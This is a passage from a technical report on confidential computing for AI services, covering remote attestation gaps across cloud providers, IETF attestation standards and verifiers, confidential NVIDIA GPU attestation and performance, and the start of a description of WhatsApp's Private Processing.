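None of the five products let customers verify the whole trusted computing base (TCB). Each had a different gap, so a check written for one provider did not fill the gap at another.

Azure intervened most in the attestation of ordinary VMs. At startup, a layer of Microsoft software called a paravisor requested a report from the hardware and stored it in a virtual TPM. The VMs could not request one themselves. The stored report could not include the client's nonce, which did not exist yet. It included a hash of data containing the virtual TPM's key, and the virtual TPM could sign newer evidence with that key. But the same closed paravisor ran the virtual TPM, so the newer evidence was only as trustworthy as Microsoft's software.

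Microsoft also offered a verifier, Microsoft Azure Attestation, which ran in an SGX enclave. Customers could check the enclave's evidence, but its code was closed, so they could only compare the measurement with a value from Microsoft. They could use another verifier instead, but it would still receive the stored report.

AWS was the only provider with open-source firmware, so a customer could rebuild it and get the same launch measurement. But AWS processed the customer's disk image with a closed tool before launch, and the customer could not export the result. When Eisoldt and colleagues changed the settings for secure boot, which allows only signed software to start, they saw no change in the measurement. The attestation report could therefore have been valid even if the operating system had been tampered with.

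Google let VMs request evidence directly, with a fresh nonce. Of the five products, only Google's TDX product had measurements that could identify a particular VM's software at startup, because the run-time registers covered the kernel. But Google's closed firmware made those measurements, and customers could check the firmware only against Google's own reference values.

Eisoldt and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, strictly speaking, these gaps make the products superfluous. A rogue administrator who controls a hypervisor but cannot change the approved firmware still has to get past the hardware's protection. Published reference values also make it harder for a provider to secretly give one customer a different firmware build. But the study does refute the stronger claim that customers no longer need to trust the provider.

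Eisoldt and colleagues offer more speculative explanations for the gaps. They suggest that governments may press providers to keep access to data, that customers may lack the skill to supply their own firmware, and that some customers mainly want protection from their business partners. They did not test these explanations.

### What has changed since the study

In *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, presented in February, Suzaki (2026) reported tests on the same three providers and on Sakura, another cloud provider. He could now also test TDX on Azure. Azure still delivered its evidence through the virtual TPM on both AMD and Intel machines, while the other providers' VMs used the chip makers' own device interfaces.

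The two TDX services used the same Intel-designed run-time registers differently. On Google Cloud, the first three registers contained hashes, while on Azure all four contained only zeros, and Azure did not provide the event log. A verifier that checks the kernel through these registers would accept a correct VM on Google Cloud but reject every VM on Azure. Suzaki also found that Microsoft's verifier and an open-source tool displayed the bytes of the launch measurement in opposite orders, so a program that compared the two as text would find a mismatch even though the measurement was the same.

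The operating system's SEV-SNP privilege level also differed between clouds. It ran at level 0, the most privileged, on AWS and Google Cloud, and at level 2 on Sakura. Azure's report gave level 0, but Suzaki suspected that the operating system actually ran at level 2, because Microsoft describes a design in which the virtual TPM occupies level 0. The expected value in the pseudocode's `VMPL` line therefore depends on the cloud.

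Microsoft has also released OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor, but Azure was not yet using it in the products that Eisoldt and colleagues examined. If customers can rebuild the version that Azure runs and match its measurement, they can verify that layer themselves, but they will still need a check designed for evidence from a virtual TPM. Suzaki guesses that Azure will deliver Arm CCA evidence the same way on its Cobalt 200 processors. A verifier for Azure would then need similar code to collect evidence from AMD, Intel and Arm machines, but could not reuse that code for the same chips in another cloud.

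## Which attestation standards exist, and what do they unify?

Published standards now give attestation messages from every vendor a common vocabulary and wrapper, and drafts add common formats for reference values and attestation results. None of them makes AMD's report and Intel's quote mean the same thing, so a verifier still needs separate checks for each platform.

Most of this work comes from one Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group, Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (RATS), whose architecture supplied terms such as verifier and relying party. The IETF publishes finished documents as numbered RFCs, and "Proposed Standard" is the first level of its formal standards. Unfinished documents circulate as Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless renewed. Two open-source verifiers, Veraison and Trustee, already use some of the drafts.

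| Document | What it covers | Status | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATS architecture (RFC 9334) | Roles and messages | Published January 2023 | The other documents build on it |
| Entity Attestation Token, EAT (RFC 9711) | Signed claims about a device | Proposed Standard, April 2025 | Arm CCA emits it; Intel has a draft profile; SEV-SNP reports have their own format |
| Conceptual Message Wrapper, CMW (RFC 9999) | A container for any attestation message | Proposed Standard, July 2026 | Veraison; Intel's draft profile |
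| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, CoRIM | Reference values and endorsements | Draft, revised June 2026 | Veraison; draft profiles exist for Arm, Intel and AMD |
| EAT Attestation Result, EAR | The verifier's result | Draft, revised May 2026 | Veraison and Trustee produce it |

### One AMD report, from chip to verdict

Suppose the chatbot runs in an SEV-SNP confidential VM. A client sends a nonce and gets back AMD's signed report. The RATS architecture defines each participant's role but not the report's format.

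#### The token

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a common format for attestation reports. An EAT is a set of claims, such as a nonce or a hardware version, encoded in one of two existing token formats, one text-based and the other compact binary. No single set of claims suits every device, so EAT relies on profiles. In a companion document, Lundblade, Birkholz and Fossati explain that a profile specifies which claims, encoding and signature schemes a token's sender and receiver must support.

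AMD's report is not an EAT. Software could copy its fields into one, but AMD's signature covers the original bytes, so the verifier would still need the original report. The chatbot's evidence therefore stays in AMD's format.

#### The wrapper

The wrapper accepts the report as it is. In its simplest form, which Birkholz, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *RATS Conceptual Messages Wrapper (CMW)*, call a record, it has a type, a value and an optional number for the kind of message:

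```
[ "application/vnd.amd.sev-snp.attestation-report",
  "(the report, encoded as text)",
  4 ]
```

The 4 stands for evidence. Reference values, endorsements, results and policies have numbers of their own.

The wrapper lets the same client code forward an AMD report or a TDX quote to the verifier without parsing either. According to the RFC Editor's announcement (2026) of RFC 9999, it also lets message formats change without each protocol redefining how it handles them. Several records can travel together as a labeled collection, for example one for a server's processor and another for its network card.

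However, the document defines "only" an encapsulation, as Birkholz and colleagues put it, and leaves the sender to protect the contents. AMD's signature still provides that protection here.

#### The reference values

The verifier reads the type and passes the report to its AMD code, which checks the signature. The verifier also needs the expected measurements, and CoRIM provides a common format for them.

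Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, describe a file that links an environment, such as one type of chip, to expected measurements or signing keys. They also specify how a verifier should use it:

1. The verifier authenticates the evidence and adds its claims to a list, recording that the attested machine made them.
2. When a reference value matches a claim, the verifier records the issuer of that value as a further authority for the claim.
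3. When the conditions of an endorsement match, the verifier adds the endorser's own statements, such as a laboratory's test result.

A policy can then specify which company must vouch for each claim. In principle, the cloud provider could publish values for its firmware, and the chatbot company could publish values for its kernel. AMD's single launch measurement makes this harder, because somebody has to calculate one hash for all the components together.

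A profile written by a Google engineer translates AMD's attestation report into CoRIM's terms (Glaze, 2025, *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT*). Some fields translate well, such as AMD's debugging bit, which becomes a standard flag that any CoRIM program can compare. The patch level becomes eight version numbers, but the profile labels them only by position, so whoever writes the reference values still has to know AMD's layout for each chip.

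The AMD profile is also unfinished. In Glaze's July 2025 draft, two lists number the same fields differently, with the guest's security version as item 1 in one and item 32 in the other. Programmers who followed different lists would produce files that do not match.

#### The result

The verifier finally sends the client an EAR. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an EAT that names the verifier's software, gives the time of issue and contains a verdict on each attested component. An EAR can also include the original evidence, so that an auditor can repeat the check.

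The details are in a "trustworthiness vector", a set of up to eight claims that Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, define separately. Each claim is a small integer. Values from 2 to 31 are "affirming", those from 32 to 95 are a "warning", and those from 96 to 127 are "contraindicated", meaning that the verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in that respect. Values of 0 and 1 express no judgment, and negative numbers mostly allow for non-standard reasons. For the chatbot, a verifier might fill in the vector like this:

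| Claim | What the verifier judges | Possible value for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| `hardware` | Whether the chip and firmware are genuine | 2, or 32 if the firmware has a known flaw |
| `executables` | Whether the loaded code is approved | 3: approved code loaded at boot |
| `configuration` | Whether the settings are safe | 2: a known, approved configuration |
| `runtime-opaque` | Whether the host can see the program's memory | 2, implied by the type of TEE |
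| `storage-opaque` | Whether the VM encrypts secrets on disk | Depends on the VM's software |
| `file-system` | Whether the files on disk are approved | No claim |
| `instance-identity` | Whether the verifier recognizes this particular machine | No claim |
| `sourced-data` | Whether data from other systems is trustworthy | No claim |

The overall status cannot be better than the worst claim in the vector, so a hardware value of 32 makes the overall status at best a warning. The main benefit of the common format is that the client no longer needs to interpret AMD's fields.

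### The same verdict can mean different things

The standards define how to record a warning, but not when a verifier should give one. In the earlier firmware example, where 400 servers still ran firmware with a known flaw, one verifier could give them a value of 32 for hardware, and a stricter one could give them 96. Voit and colleagues expect each verifier to publish the kinds of checks it performs, but they leave the logic behind each value out of scope. The working group's charter also excludes formats for the policies that verifiers and relying parties apply, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

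A missing claim can mislead a careless client even more. Fossati and colleagues give an example result for an Arm CCA machine, with separate verdicts on the platform and the realm. The realm's status is "affirming", although the verifier judged only its identity and made no claim about its code. The verifier may not have had reference values for the customer's program, and the draft leaves the relying party to complete the check. A chat app that read only the status would accept a realm running any program.

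The vector also leaves out some differences between TEEs. The best value for `runtime-opaque` requires encrypted memory that the operating system and hypervisor cannot read. It does not require the hardware to detect old data replayed into memory, so older SGX chips with that protection and newer ones without it could receive the same value. Voit and colleagues acknowledge that relying parties need not treat different types of TEE as equivalent, and recommend that they ask for the type, so a client that follows this advice still needs some vendor-specific knowledge.

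A successful check means different things at different verification services. When the Google engineer wrote *Move fast, make shit*, Intel's service checked that a TDX quote was genuine and that the platform's patch level was acceptable, but did not compare the VM's measurements with reference values. Microsoft's service checked that the quote was genuine and returned the measurements for customers to compare. Google's service checked the startup of one Google product, using a virtual TPM that the host provided. All three could issue a signed token for a successful check, but a customer who switched services would have to find out which checks the new one omitted.

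### Veraison and Trustee put the vendor code in one place

A shared verifier saves each relying party from writing its own AMD and Intel checks. Veraison began as Arm's reference verifier and is now a Linux Foundation project under the Confidential Computing Consortium. It has a plug-in for each type of evidence, and Internet-Drafts document its inputs and outputs. The Google engineer says Arm therefore offers the most complete public description of the whole attestation process. He or she attributes this to Arm's business of licensing designs for other companies to build, which requires clear documentation.

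Veraison's software for EAR is less mature than its documentation. Fossati and colleagues rate the Go library, which Veraison's verifier uses to produce results, as alpha. They rate the C and Rust libraries for programs that receive those results as pre-alpha.

Trustee belongs to the Confidential Containers project. Its attestation service picks a driver for the platform, and the driver checks the evidence and extracts the claims. A second service supplies reference values, and a policy engine compares them with the claims. Trustee's key broker then gives an approved enclave its secrets. For the chatbot, the secret would be the key to the model's weights.

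Both projects reduce duplicated work, but someone still has to write, install and update the code for every platform. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) also points out that this code usually runs with the verifier's full privileges. The code has to parse certificates and other data from machines that may be hostile, and such parsing has often led to vulnerabilities. A bug in the AMD code could therefore let an attacker take over the verifier and forge results for Intel machines too.

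### TrustMee sends the checking code with the evidence

TrustMee removes vendor-specific code from the verifier by having the attested machine supply it. The machine sends its evidence and a WebAssembly program to check it. The verifier runs the program only if a trusted party has signed it, and uses a sandbox to keep it from interfering with the rest of the verifier.

Every checking program has the same interface. It receives the evidence, the expected value of the 64-byte report-data field and the expected hash of any startup data, and returns a list of claims. The verifier compares these claims with reference values, applies its policy and signs an EAR. A company could therefore introduce a new TEE without waiting for every verifier to install an update.

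Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built TrustMee as a driver for Trustee and converted Trustee's existing SEV-SNP and TDX checks to WebAssembly. Both worked from start to finish. The researchers have not yet tried SGX, Arm CCA or TrustZone, and Veraison would need a separate plug-in.

They compared TrustMee with Trustee's ordinary drivers, running most tests 100 times on an Intel server:

| Extra time with TrustMee | SEV-SNP | TDX |
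|---|---|---|
| Whole request, with certificates to download | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| Whole request, without downloads | About 4 times as long in total | 8.6% |
| Vendor-specific check alone | About 8 times as long in total | 6.3% |

The TDX results make WebAssembly look faster than it is. Intel's checking library was hard to convert to WebAssembly, so the researchers replaced it with another library, which was also faster. When they used the same replacement in Trustee's ordinary TDX driver, WebAssembly caused a slowdown similar to the one for SEV-SNP. The slowdown occurs mainly because WebAssembly programs cannot use the processor's special instructions for cryptography. It matters little for a chatbot that attests once per connection, because downloading certificates takes longer than checking them.

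TrustMee requires users to trust whoever signs the checking program. A signer who approves a faulty program could make the verifier accept false evidence. According to the TrustMee paper, the result identifies the program, so users can trace a false claim to its signer, and the sandbox stops one vendor's program from passing off its claims as another's. If the signer is the chip maker, users already trust that company.

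The prototype uses a single pair of signing keys. A real deployment would need a system for issuing and revoking keys. It would also have to block old programs with known bugs, because their signatures would remain valid.

The checking programs also need network access to fetch certificates from AMD or Intel. The verifier could restrict them to a list of approved servers, but someone would have to update that list for each new vendor. The reference values and policies remain partly vendor-specific, because the meaning of the claims depends on each chip maker's fields. TrustMee makes the checking code easier to distribute but does not make the platforms' claims equivalent.

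### A TPM as a second witness

A trusted platform module (TPM) is another way to reduce dependence on the processor's maker. It stores startup measurements in registers much like TDX's run-time registers and signs them with its own key. TPMs from different manufacturers follow one specification, so a verifier can use largely the same code to read their evidence.

In 2025, a post on the website of the CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, proposed combining TPM evidence with the processor's own report. The process has four steps:

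1. The server's physical TPM creates a signing key, and a certificate authority issues a certificate for it. The customer can choose this authority, which could be part of its own company.
2. When a confidential VM starts, a virtual TPM in a protected part of that VM creates another key. The hypervisor forwards its request for a certificate to the physical TPM, which obtains one with the authority's help.
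3. The virtual TPM measures the VM's startup and signs a report.
4. The verifier follows the certificates from the authority to the physical TPM and then to the virtual one, and compares the measurements with reference values. It can check the processor's report as well.

According to the post, a first version is in production on servers with Chinese-made Hygon processors and uses CSV, Hygon's own design for confidential VMs. The software builds on Trustee. Support for AMD and Intel was still in development, and the post includes no performance or security test results.

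The proposal requires trust in two more parties, the certificate authority and the TPM's manufacturer. It still requires trust in the chip maker, because a TPM does not encrypt the VM's memory or stop the hypervisor from accessing it. On AMD servers, the virtual TPM itself would depend on SEV-SNP's privilege levels for protection.

The certificate request in step 2 is a weak point because it passes through the hypervisor, and the post does not describe how the authority confirms that the key belongs to a genuine virtual TPM. A dishonest host might therefore obtain a certificate for a fake one. To prevent this, the verifier should also require the processor's report, with a hash of the virtual TPM's key in it. If the verifier accepted either kind of evidence alone, an attacker would only have to defeat the weaker one.

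### What the other standards bodies cover

Standards from other bodies mostly set requirements or cover related technology. ISO and IEC publish the TPM specification as ISO/IEC 11889. IEEE has a standard for machine learning on shared data inside TEEs (IEEE 2830) and a more general one for secure computing with TEEs (IEEE 2952). Europe's ETSI specifies an interface for moving sensitive functions into a trusted environment (TS 103 457), and China's national standard GB/T 41388 sets basic security requirements for TEEs. Buyers can use these standards to compare products or write contracts, but verifying SEV-SNP or TDX attestation still requires vendor-specific steps.

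The Confidential Computing Consortium contributes definitions, hosts shared code, including Veraison, and gives competing companies a place to talk. The Google engineer notes that the consortium's charter does not cover standardizing hypervisors, the source of many differences between clouds.

### Are the standards too slow and too loose?

The IETF's work has been slow, and chip makers have kept shipping new formats in the meantime. More than three years passed between the architecture and the wrapper, and CoRIM and EAR were still drafts in mid-2026. One version of the trustworthiness vector (Voit and colleagues, 2025) lapsed in February 2026, three months before its replacement appeared.

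Developers can use the EAR draft before it is published, as Veraison and Trustee have, but it may still change. Every EAR must contain an identifier for the exact version of the format. The sample token in the appendix to the May 2026 draft still has an identifier from 2023, which the draft's rules no longer allow. The draft's security section contains only a "TODO".

CoRIM's complexity is a separate problem. The IETF's *Shepherd writeup* (2025), by the person guiding the draft toward publication, calls CoRIM needed and well designed but also "quite complex/tedious". Nearly everyone who had implemented it was also one of its authors, so there was little evidence that outsiders could follow the text. In *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09* (2025), Salz, a reviewer from another part of the IETF, doubted that the format was needed and suggested splitting the document in two. The working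 group later planned to split the draft to make it easier to read.

Another possible criticism is that many fields are optional. All eight claims in the trustworthiness vector are optional, and a client can ask the verifier to leave out the whole vector, although Fossati and colleagues advise against it. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a TPM alone cannot show that memory is hidden from the host, and a process-level enclave may have no file system to check. A profile for AI services could fix the problem by making certain claims, such as `executables`, mandatory. Until then, each client has to list the claims it requires and reject results that lack them.

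Vendor profiles bring back some of the old fragmentation. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026) extends CoRIM with measurement types that only Intel uses. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) leaves the content and length of part of the platform's configuration data to the manufacturer. The verifier can compare those bytes with expected ones, but the standard does not define what they mean. A verifier must also reject a whole CoRIM file if it does not recognize the profile. This is safer than guessing, but a new vendor's files are unusable until verifiers add support.

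The case for profiles is that they make the differences public and put them into a common language. A programmer can reuse the same parser, signature checks and comparison rules for every vendor, and add only the parts that differ. *Evidence Transformations* (D'Amato, Draper and Smith, 2025) applies the same idea to several other evidence formats by converting them to CoRIM's internal form. One of the three works at AMD, but their draft does not cover the SEV-SNP report. They accept that a verifier must interpret some of the evidence before converting it.

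Profiles can also extend the standards to AI. A draft submitted to the IETF in February 2026 proposes standard EAT claims for AI agents, including the integrity of a model's parameters and the origin of its training data. If vendors adopted it, a client could look for the hash of the chatbot's weights under the same name on every platform. The client would still have to know which software calculated the hash and whether the platform's measurements cover that software.

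## What does adding a GPU change?

A GPU adds a second TEE to the service, with its own manufacturer, firmware, keys and evidence. AMD's report and Intel's quote cover the processor and the confidential VM, but most of a large model's computation runs on the GPU, which neither document covers.

A small model can run without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that SGX and TDX slowed Llama 2 by about 4% to 10% when it ran entirely on a server's CPU. Larger models need a GPU because CPUs are too slow for them, even without protection.

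Disks and network cards don't need their own TEEs, because a confidential VM can encrypt data before handing it to them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that a GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs a readable copy in its own memory. Normally the host's administrators can read that memory through PCI Express (PCIe), the connection between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA blocked this access with a confidential mode, introduced in its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). The mode works only with a confidential VM on an AMD or Intel processor.

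### How a confidential VM checks the GPU

Most of NVIDIA's design is closed, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it on an H100 by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give the company's own outline. Together they describe this sequence:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. A firewall on the GPU then blocks the host from a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory, and from most of its control registers.
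2. The host assigns the GPU to the confidential VM. NVIDIA's driver inside the VM loads the GPU's firmware, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on it.
3. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authenticating devices. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
4. A verifier in the VM collects five certificates that link the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case the driver is compromised, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
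5. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver, and compares them.
6. If everything matches, the VM can mark the GPU as ready and run programs on it.

The GPU signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. A successful check shows that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA approved. Customers cannot inspect most of that firmware or calculate the reference values themselves.

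Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA does not document what these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them reveal something useful.

### The staging buffer

After the check, the VM and the GPU still cannot read each other's protected memory. They exchange data through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in ordinary memory that the host can read. To send a prompt, the driver encrypts it and puts it in the buffer. The GPU copies it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into protected memory. The answer returns the same way. Both sides count messages and use the count in the encryption, so a message that the host replays fails the integrity check.

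The encryption covers the prompts, but Gu and colleagues found that the headers of the driver's commands to the GPU were readable, so a host could follow the GPU's activity. By changing the queue positions in those headers, the host might also repeat, reorder or drop commands. The duration of some transfers revealed their approximate size. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA.

The detour also slows transfers. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured transfers to a B300, a GPU from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, and found that confidential mode cut their speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. With an H200, the speed fell to about 10. But calculations inside the B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed.

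Small transfers slow down the most, because some take about 330 microseconds to set up regardless of size. AI software normally starts a copy and does other work while the copy finishes. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy, so this technique can slow it down. With its default settings, the widely used inference program vLLM took 287 seconds to load the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS. A loader that Yin and Wang designed around the bottleneck took 8.4 seconds.

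#### How much slower is inference?

Benchmark results from 2026 differ widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, on B200 GPUs. They tested the same server with protection on and off, and took medians of five runs for their main results. Yin and Wang tested smaller models on a B300, mostly with one run each. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers the older Hopper generation. All three studies used TDX.

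| Hardware | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| One B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 21% |
| One B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% |

Much of the disagreement comes from software settings. Asad and Grunseid tuned their software for confidential mode and found performance losses of 30% to 40% when the settings were poorly suited to it. One remedy is to record the GPU commands for each token and replay them with a single command, so fewer commands cross the encrypted channel. In a synthetic test, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected time.

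The measured slowdown also depends on the baseline. In the Qwen3.6-27B test, the unprotected B300 produced 4,522 tokens per second and the protected one 3,550. When Yin and Wang turned off vLLM's overlapping of work, the protected speed rose to 4,104. That is 1% below an unprotected GPU with the same setting, but 9% below the fastest unprotected result. The 9% figure is the better measure of how much speed an operator loses to confidentiality, because without protection the operator would leave overlapping on.

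NVIDIA advertises that Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode can reach up to 98% of their unprotected speed. This is achievable, but it depends on the workload. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that the delay between tokens on Blackwell grew by about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode. With unadapted software, it grew by about 30% on busy GPUs and more than doubled with few simultaneous requests. In their training tests, throughput fell by 18% to 32%. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs all its models in enclaves, so the company has an interest in the subject, but its own models are also slowed.

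### Attaching the GPU directly

The long-term solution is to let the GPU read and write the confidential VM's private memory directly. This requires three standards. SPDM authenticates the GPU and sets up keys. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) uses hardware at both ends of a PCIe link to encrypt the traffic and detect changes to it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a confidential VM and what it may access.

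TDISP relies on a trusted program on the processor's side, called the TEE security manager, and on a counterpart inside the device. The host asks the security manager to secure the link and assign the GPU. The security manager authenticates the GPU through SPDM, and both ends of the link receive IDE keys. The GPU's configuration is then locked so that the host cannot change it after the check. The VM examines the GPU's evidence and decides whether to accept the GPU. If the VM accepts it, the GPU enters TDISP's "RUN" state and can access private memory without the staging buffer. The processor still blocks devices that the VM has not accepted.

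These standards give different makers' devices a common way to connect, but each processor maker builds the security manager differently. According to *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a set of changes for Linux 6.19, AMD runs it as firmware on a separate coprocessor, while Intel and Arm run it as software in a protected mode of the main processor. Linux hides many of these differences behind a shared interface, though Williams says some "leak through at times".

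Support was still incomplete in the second half of 2026:

- **Linux** gained basic link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists the remaining phases: locking and accepting a device, giving it access to private memory, and passing its certificates and measurements to the VM.
- **AMD** calls its version SEV-TIO. Kardashevskiy's patches from that February covered the second of the four phases.
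- **Intel** calls its version TDX Connect. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, submitted link encryption for it in March, aiming at Linux 7.1, and Sathyanarayanan was still reviewing the patches in July.
- **Arm** is helping to develop the shared Linux interface, which will also serve CCA.
- **NVIDIA** built the hardware support into Blackwell, which NVIDIA calls the first GPU capable of it. But Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of its driver used only staging buffers, and the Blackwell benchmarks above still used them with version 595.

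In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids server chips and expand TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. An SGX enclave currently signs TDX quotes, so later chips will need a new signer, and verifiers will probably need a new check.

### What changed after Hopper

Hopper encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not between GPUs. A model too large for one GPU must run on several, which constantly exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one confidential VM. This keeps other customers off the links, but someone who tapped the hardware could still read the unencrypted traffic.

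| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Probably the same | Protected, according to NVIDIA |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link to the processor | Encrypted, through staging buffers | The same, with hardware for direct access | Encrypted |
| GPUs per protected group | One or eight | One, two, four or eight | 72 |

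Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, with little loss of speed. Verma and Drean found that large transfers between GPUs kept 89% of their normal speed on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt them. Small transfers took about 10 to 15 microseconds longer than normal on both.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts data in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does, but they studied performance and took the security properties as given. Yin and Wang describe the memory as unencrypted, as do Verma and Drean. Their account is more likely because it fits what Gu and colleagues found on the H100. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues think such an attempt would probably destroy the chip.

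Blackwell also lets several customers share one set of GPUs and switches, which creates a new gap in attestation. Fabric Manager, a host program that the operator controls, divides the GPUs into groups and sets the routes between them. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check each GPU's report and the state of its links, but not which version of Fabric Manager ran or what routes it set. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the customer still depends on Fabric Manager.

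NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors in one rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes them as a single security domain, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection in the rack. Customers would have to trust one chip maker instead of two. However, a full check would have to cover 108 chips as well as the switches, and verifiers need code for another processor, Vera.

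Other companies protect their own accelerators. Google runs its Private AI Compute service on its TPU chips, inside what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Gu and colleagues also cite research on protected versions of neural processing units and of Graphcore's AI chips, called IPUs. A verifier for NVIDIA's GPU reports would need new code and new reference values to check any of these.

### Why the combinations multiply

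Suppose a company offers its chatbot on three processor platforms (SEV-SNP, TDX and, in the future, Arm CCA) and two GPU generations (Hopper and Blackwell), and supports four firmware releases for each GPU generation. It has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations to test and approve. One new firmware release for each generation would add six, and a third GPU generation with four releases would add twelve.

The number of reference values grows more slowly than the number of tests. A verifier checks the processor's and the GPU's reports separately, so it needs three sets of values for the processors and eight for the GPUs, 11 in total. Tests have to cover the whole system because some faults appear only in particular combinations of parts. For example, when Yin and Wang gave a confidential VM a single B300, GPU programs failed to start until they disabled NVLink in the VM. Outdated state in the host's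 Fabric Manager also blocked their eight-GPU test.

The real number can be higher because drivers and operating systems also change. For instance, NVIDIA says Hopper's eight-GPU mode needs driver version 570 or later and a minimum firmware version.

### Two valid reports can come from two machines

A client that receives a valid TDX quote and a valid GPU report cannot assume that the VM is using that GPU. If the approved VM doesn't check its own GPU, a dishonest operator could give it one in ordinary mode and forward a report from a protected GPU in another server. Both signatures would be valid, but the operator could read the prompts in the unprotected GPU's memory.

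To prevent this, the VM has to check the GPU over the same SPDM session that it will use for data. SPDM lets the GPU sign the key exchange with its certified key, which shows that the GPU with that certificate is at the other end of the encrypted channel. The processor's measurements must also cover the software that does this check, and that software must not start the model if the check fails. A client that approves those measurements can then rely on the VM's check of the GPU.

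Some clients will want to check the GPU report themselves. The VM can add the report to the hash that already ties the client's nonce and the TLS key to the processor's evidence, so that the operator cannot swap the GPU report afterward. But the hash shows only that the VM had the report, so the client still needs to know that the VM's software confirmed which GPU it came from. The message wrapper in RFC 9999 can carry both reports together, but it does not prove that they came from the same machine.

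A server with eight GPUs needs a report from each one. If the verifier counted valid reports without comparing the GPUs' identities, one protected GPU could supply all eight while the other seven were unprotected. On Hopper, the verifier should also check the switches, because the data that crosses them is unencrypted.

The host can also detach one GPU and attach another after startup. A reset destroys the old session keys, so the replacement cannot decrypt earlier traffic. The VM still has to repeat the whole check before it sends new prompts, because a program that checked the GPU only once would accept whatever device the host attached next.

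None of this has to slow down the model, because the checks happen when a GPU or a client connects, not for every token. *EnclaveX* (2026) presents an attestation layer for confidential VMs with GPUs. The layer added no measurable delay to inference compared with an ordinary TDX VM using an H200 in confidential mode.

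## Which failures of AI services come from platform differences?

The documented failures of AI services in TEEs come more often from ordinary programming mistakes than from differences between vendors. Platform differences matter mainly because they affect whether attestation exposes a mistake and require developers to write a separate check for each vendor. The most detailed evidence concerns WhatsApp's Private Processing, for which Meta has published the design and an outside review.

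### How Private Processing handles a message

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers normally cannot read them. Features such as summarizing unread messages need a model too large for a phone, so a user who wants them has to send readable text to a server. Private Processing sends it to confidential VMs on AMD SEV-SNP processors. The VMs that run the models also use NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The October 2026 version of Meta's white paper describes the steps:

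1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. The phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides its internet address from Meta. Meta's gateway then picks a VM without knowing who is asking, so a dishonest insider cannot easily steer one person to a compromised machine.
3. The phone and the VM set up an attested TLS connection. The phone checks AMD's signature, the firmware versions and the VM's settings, and looks for proof that Cloudflare has logged the software.
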